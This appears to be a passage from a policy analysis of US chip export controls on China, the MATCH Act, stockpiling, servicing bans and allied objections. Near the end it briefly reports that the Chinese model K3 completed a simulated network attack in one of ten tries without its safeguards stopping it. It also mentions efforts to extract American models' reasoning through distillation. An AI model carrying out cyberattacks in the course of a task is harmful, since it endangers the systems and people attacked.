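Evidence that the shortage reduces the use of Chinese models is weaker. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that China makes far fewer chips than its AI companies need to serve the global public. Yet K3 cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8 when it came out, according to Axios, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. These prices are lower than one might expect if capacity were that tight, but they don't rule out a shortage. A company may accept losses to win customers, or ration its service by means other than price.

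Open weights also make the use of Chinese models less dependent on China's chip supply. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran it on H200s and B200s in the cloud, and any company outside China can do the same. A chip shortage in China costs DeepSeek some revenue from foreign customers but doesn't stop them from using its model.

### What would have happened without the controls?

To measure the effect of the controls on models, an analyst would need to know how far behind Chinese models would be without them:

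effect of the controls = actual gap − gap without controls

There is no good way to estimate the second gap. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first broad American rule, so it has no baseline from before the rule. There is also no country to compare with China that has similar engineers and money but could buy chips freely.

Stockpiles also make it hard to tell when the controls began to have an effect. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous in early 2025, on Nvidia's H800, which the October 2023 rule had banned from sale to China. R1 doesn't show that the 2023 rule failed, because the rule came too late to stop DeepSeek from getting those chips. Huawei's progress is hard to date for the same reason, since the company built many of its accelerators from stockpiled parts.

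Distillation probably makes the gap smaller than it would otherwise be. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, Constantin reports, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, and that it had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. If better safeguards can slow a developer, some of its earlier progress must have come from American models.

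Nobody has measured how much the controls have slowed advanced AI development in China. Anthropic says that Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation and wants tighter export controls, but it competes with the companies it accuses (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). American agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, though analysts also credit efficiency for the narrowing gap (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). scaling01 says that following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which directions work.

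Efficiency is hard to separate from the controls, because scarce chips give developers a reason to pursue it. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese researchers shifted towards compute-saving methods, such as model compression, after the 2022 controls. China's other strengths have less to do with the controls. It already had a large scientific workforce and now publishes more AI research than any other country.

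American rules don't explain the whole shortage in 2026, because Beijing also limits imports. If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong in November, letting them in would have added about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total for Chinese compute at the end of 2025.

### Working, futile or self-defeating?

Fedasiuk and Torres think that the controls work but have gaps. Their best evidence that the controls work is China's lack of EUV machines and the small output of its chip industry. Moonshot's K3 model doesn't contradict that, even though Fedasiuk then concluded that China had caught up in models. A country with a weak chip industry can still have strong models if its developers rent good chips abroad, as Moonshot did. K3 is therefore better evidence of gaps in the controls than of a failure to restrict Chinese chipmaking.

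Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that hardware controls were futile. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent trained on H20s, which it could buy legally at the time. To save calculations, Tencent used a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. It also did much of the arithmetic with shorter numbers and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to split the model across many chips. The H20's large memory helped because a model can be split into fewer pieces, so the chips spend less time communicating.

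The example confirms that thresholds that ignore memory are weak. It is weaker evidence that the controls are futile, because Gupta and colleagues compared Hunyuan-Large with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and not with the best closed American ones. American developers could also use the same techniques on better chips, and Tencent might have trained a stronger model, or the same one sooner, with H100s.

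Chinese models kept improving even after Washington restricted the H20, which supports part of the argument that hardware controls are futile. But Moonshot expects that the wait between its models could double if it loses its rented Nvidia chips. This suggests that compute still matters a great deal and that the controls are not entirely futile.

Jin and colleagues describe a different kind of drawback. They think uncertain access to chips and foreign models made open models more valuable in China, because Chinese companies can run and adapt them without permission. To test this, they did an event study, comparing "forking" shortly before and after major American policy events. Forking is when a developer makes a personal copy of a software project to change it.

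Around these events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese-associated language-model project and by 0.012 per American one. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to compute.

The pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. If a popular Chinese model came out in the same weeks as an American rule, forks would rise whether or not developers cared about the rule. Both governments had also promoted open-source AI before the chip controls tightened, so some of the shift would have happened anyway. Forks also show only that people are interested in a project, which doesn't mean anyone built a better model from it.

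Nvidia argues for selling chips to China on the grounds that Huawei gains the customers Nvidia loses. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. Bernstein Research, which Forkast cites, expects the domestic share of China's AI chip supply to rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, and China's production capacity to exceed its demand by 2028.

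Huawei is gaining revenue that it can spend on better chips, but Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with its orders. While that lasts, selling more Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's compute and take few sales from Huawei. Nvidia's argument becomes stronger if Bernstein is right about 2028, because each Nvidia chip could then displace a Chinese one. The argument also assumes that Beijing would let Nvidia keep its customers, and the rationing of the H200 puts that in doubt.

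### Slowing China and slowing AI

Even if the controls have held back Chinese developers, they have probably not slowed the most advanced AI, because American companies make it. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while the controls were in force. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady pace since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step.

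The controls may speed up American developers slightly, since chips that Chinese companies can't use become available to others. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, though rental prices can fall for other reasons.

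The gain for American developers would be small. If everyone else had received all of the roughly 1 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies used abroad at the end of 2025, their compute would have grown by about 6 per cent. With the ninefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, that would bring progress forward by about ten days. The real effect would be smaller, because many of the chips would go to customers other than the leading AI companies, which don't use most of the world's compute.

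American developers also use Chinese work directly. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in both countries use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. If the controls pushed Chinese companies towards open releases and cheaper methods, Americans and everyone else can use the results. Governments cannot recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

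## Can a restriction be written so that buyers cannot get ahead of it?

Chinese companies were already hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad days before the November 2026 rule on rented chips came out. Governments can leave buyers less time than that, but the fastest kinds of restriction tend to apply to the fewest sellers.

The table compares the main designs. Its last row covers the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking tools that has been before Congress since April 2026. That row is based on the bill becoming law on 31 December and the Commerce Department using the full 240 days that a June version allows.

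| Design | Example | Official warning | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | None | The company that gets the letter |
| Rule effective on publication | American tool controls, October 2022 | None | Sellers under US rules |
| Rule with time to comply | American memory controls, December 2024 | Up to 29 days | Sellers under US rules |
| Allied rule after negotiations | Dutch controls on newer immersion machines, 2023 | 177 days | ASML |
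| Public bill | MATCH Act | About 17 months | American and allied toolmakers |

A letter from BIS takes effect as soon as the company receives it, which is how the H20 letter left Nvidia with stock it couldn't sell. A letter works best when one company dominates the market. If Lam received one for an etching tool, the buyer could order from Tokyo Electron instead.

Buyers have learned to expect new restrictions, so even a rule issued without notice doesn't surprise them completely. Short notice prevents a last-minute rush like the one for memory in December 2024, but buyers who can't predict the date have a reason to keep larger stocks all the time.

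### What the MATCH Act would restrict

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would require American officials to ask allies for matching controls and, if the allies refuse, to impose American controls on their companies. It covers all immersion lithography machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It also covers cryogenic etching tools (which work at very low temperatures), cobalt deposition tools, and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory.

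Toolmakers could not sell this equipment or its components to anyone in China, even to make ordinary chips, except factories that foreign companies such as Samsung already run there.

A second set of restrictions would bar particular factories from buying anything that US rules can reach. It covers the plants of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong and every Chinese toolmaker. It also covers any factory that one of these companies has ever controlled, or that manufactures at the direction of one of them. That would include a factory that Huawei directs but does not own, which the suspended Affiliates Rule would not cover.

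Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would claim authority over foreign tools that contain any controlled American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology.

Later in April, a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), softened most of these terms.

| | Bill of 2 April | Replacement text |
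|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to agree | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for sales | Refused | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Refused | Required, but refusal not prescribed |
| Chipmakers' factories covered | Any that the five named companies own, have owned or direct | Those making advanced chips, plus already restricted plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |

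The amendment also dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered another version for the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240-day period and would require officials to consult allies when drawing up the list of tools.

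### Seventeen months of notice

All three versions address stockpiling, but only if officials extend the deadline. To do so, officials must certify that an extension serves the national interest "despite the risk that countries of concern may take advantage of the delay", and report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. None of the versions requires such steps during the first 150 or 240 days, and none could prevent stockpiling during the months Congress was considering the bill.

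If the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 with the June deadline, the 240 days end on 28 August 2027. That is 513 days after Baumgartner introduced the bill, almost three times as long as the official warning before the Dutch controls of 2023. An extension would add two months.

Chinese companies received about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, they could receive another 59 during the 240 days, including 22 because of the 90 days that the replacement text added. Huawei already has access to enough machines for its accelerators, so the extra machines would mainly help memory makers expand.

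ASML may not have that many to spare, and machines ordered when the bill appeared may not arrive until 2027. Whether those machines arrive in time could therefore depend on the longer deadline.

Buyers had good reason to doubt that the MATCH Act would pass. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill, according to The Business Times. On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait. But a chipmaker with much to lose from a ban can find it worth ordering early even if it thinks one is unlikely.

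The bill also expires five years after it becomes law. CXMT and YMTC reportedly hold a reserve that would last until about the autumn of 2029, roughly half the time between August 2027 and the law's expiry at the end of 2031. Congress could renew the law, but a buyer that expects it to lapse knows roughly how much to store.

### Why a servicing ban is different

A ban on servicing reduces the benefit of buying early because it makes machines already in China less valuable, whereas a ban on sales doesn't affect those machines and may even make them more valuable. In the earlier invented example of a €60 million machine, buying two years ahead was worthwhile if the chance of refusal was above 10 per cent. If the machine would soon lose its accuracy without servicing, buying early would save only €25 million instead of €100 million, and the chance of refusal would have to be above 40 per cent.

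The MATCH Act defines servicing to include installation, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. A company with machines still in their crates might therefore have to install them without ASML.

Buyers can also prepare for a servicing ban, though less easily, because they can stockpile spare parts but not visits from ASML's engineers. Maintenance is due about every six months, so 17 months of warning leaves time for nearly three rounds of it. Chinese technicians can watch and learn during those visits.

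How much a ban hurts then depends on how quickly Chinese engineers learn. Suppose poorer alignment cuts the yield of 7 nm dies from 40 to 22 per cent, as in the earlier example. The factory loses a little under half a year's output if the engineers fix the problem after one year, and more than two years' output if they need five.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. This assumes that nearly all of the machines would stop working for a long time, since a handful in good condition would be enough to make Huawei's accelerators.

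A government could also target the stockpile by banning service only for machines delivered after a certain date, such as the day a bill was introduced. Companies that rushed to buy would then get machines nobody would maintain, while ASML could keep servicing the older ones. The three versions of the MATCH Act from April and June make no such distinction. A cut-off would work only if the government announced it early, since buyers can't respond to a date they don't know about.

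### The two chip bills

The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.

Chinese companies can do little to get ahead of this ban through legal purchases, because sellers already need a licence for such chips. The ban would mainly stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales as he allowed sales of the older H200. Nvidia also brings out a new generation of chips roughly every year or two, so buyers who expected the ban to lapse after eighteen months might wait for a better chip.

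The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips, to make smuggling harder. If the requirement covers only chips sold after it takes effect, untracked chips will be worth more, and smugglers will want to buy them before then.

All three bills are now in the annual defence bill, which Congress is expected to pass within days. Support grew after senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the diversion of chips to China. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

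Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, said the version of the MATCH Act in the text is softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. McGuire also said the legislation would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, although the Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three bills. Developers that rent chips abroad therefore have a new reason to secure capacity quickly.

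### Objections from The Hague and ASML

The Dutch government objects mainly to American control over Dutch exports. Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December to try to stop it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+.

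The bill gives allies time to write their own rules and lets Washington lift its controls on countries that do, which supporters can cite in its defense. But allies have little to negotiate if they must either adopt a rule or have it imposed on them. The United States already claims authority over many foreign tools and exempts 33 countries by choice, so the bill's legal claim is less new than its threat to use that authority against an ally.

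The bill would also take a bargaining tool away from Europe, which could no longer threaten to stop sales of DUV machines to China itself. In October 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested restricting those machines if China cut off rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*.

ASML argues that the act would speed up the development of Chinese competitors. Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst quoted by Zhang, expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, when the memory makers' reserve would be running down. A ban would guarantee customers for Chinese lithography companies by then.

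The bill partly addresses this by cutting off Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers. China's own immersion machines reportedly depend on Japanese components and German lenses, so losing those parts could delay the machines even as demand for them grew. Which effect is larger depends on whether Japan and Germany cooperate. ASML's argument is more convincing for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are already strong, than for lithography.

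Lost sales could also leave toolmakers with less money for research. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But the company is growing fast. Even without China, its expected sales for 2026 would be about €35.6 billion, compared with roughly €28 billion in 2024 including China.

ASML could also sell some of the machines meant for China to other customers while demand elsewhere exceeds supply, but it would not have those buyers in a slump like that of 2023. American and Japanese toolmakers would lose sales too, and those with weaker demand from other customers would find it harder to protect their research budgets.

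### Retaliation

Fedasiuk and Torres favour tighter controls but expect China to respond with restrictions of its own. Its strongest option is probably to restrict rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. China refines most of the world's supply. After reports in July 2026 that the three bills would be added to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

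The embassy statement did not commit Beijing to anything. But Washington's suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which Beijing has matched with a suspension of its own, ends on 10 January 2027, perhaps only days after the defence bill becomes law. That would give Beijing an early chance to respond.

A law would be harder to trade away than a BIS rule. The April and June versions of the MATCH Act allow one extension of the deadline and no open-ended suspension. Supporters of firm controls may welcome that, since Beijing would gain less by threatening retaliation. But the president would also have less to offer if Beijing cut off rare earths and American factories began to run short of them.

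### Speed or consultation?

Consulting allies takes time, which buyers can use to stockpile. Fedasiuk and Torres say that the Dutch were slow to align their controls, which gave Chinese companies two years to do so. But acting quickly without allies does little to restrict lithography tools, because no American company could have filled the orders. When Washington restricted American toolmakers first, the Chinese companies under restriction bought much more from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

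Washington could avoid this choice by extending its rules to foreign tools with immediate effect. That would make later enforcement harder, because Washington needs allied customs officers and companies to notice when a machine or part is diverted. Allied governments that feel coerced might also do no more than the law requires, and their companies would have a reason to redesign their machines without American parts.

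Governments could instead negotiate in private and announce identical rules on the same day. The Netherlands has shown that it can act quickly. In September 2024, its rules and the American ones came one day apart. But secrecy is difficult. The press reported the 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan before the two countries announced their rules.

A temporary freeze on deliveries would give allies time to talk without giving buyers time to stock up. The MATCH Act would instead let deliveries continue for up to 300 days while officials negotiate. A freeze would be costly for ASML if the talks dragged on, and the Dutch government might refuse one for the same reasons it opposes the bill. A freeze would probably have the best chance if the Dutch government imposed it itself, with a short time limit.

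### Quotas, performance limits and open sales

A quota would let China buy a fixed number of machines each year. Companies couldn't bring forward several years of purchases, and ASML would keep some revenue and access to Chinese factories. But a quota based on past sales would reward whoever had bought the most beforehand. Even 20 immersion machines a year would be more than Huawei's accelerators need, so a quota of that size could slow the expansion of memory factories but would barely reduce the supply of logic dies.

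Fedasiuk and Torres prefer limits based on what a machine can do, measured by properties such as its aperture and how accurately it aligns successive patterns. Officials would then no longer have to judge what a buyer intended to make. Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that buyers might import restricted components separately and assemble the machines in China, so they would extend the limits to vital components.

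Companies could also get around a technical threshold. Nvidia repeatedly designed AI chips that fell just below the thresholds, and Chinese factories already upgrade their older lithography machines, so a machine could be below the limit when ASML ships it and above it a year later. The original MATCH Act avoids this by covering every immersion machine, but it would also stop sales of machines for making ordinary chips.

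The opposite policy would be to keep selling, so that Chinese factories stay dependent on foreign machines. A company that trusts its supplier has no reason to stockpile and less reason to try an inferior Chinese tool. But buyers would have to believe the sales would continue, and after the restrictions of the past few years, a promise from one American administration is unlikely to convince them. Beijing would also have to accept the dependence, and its rule on domestic equipment and its rationing of the H200 suggest it would not.
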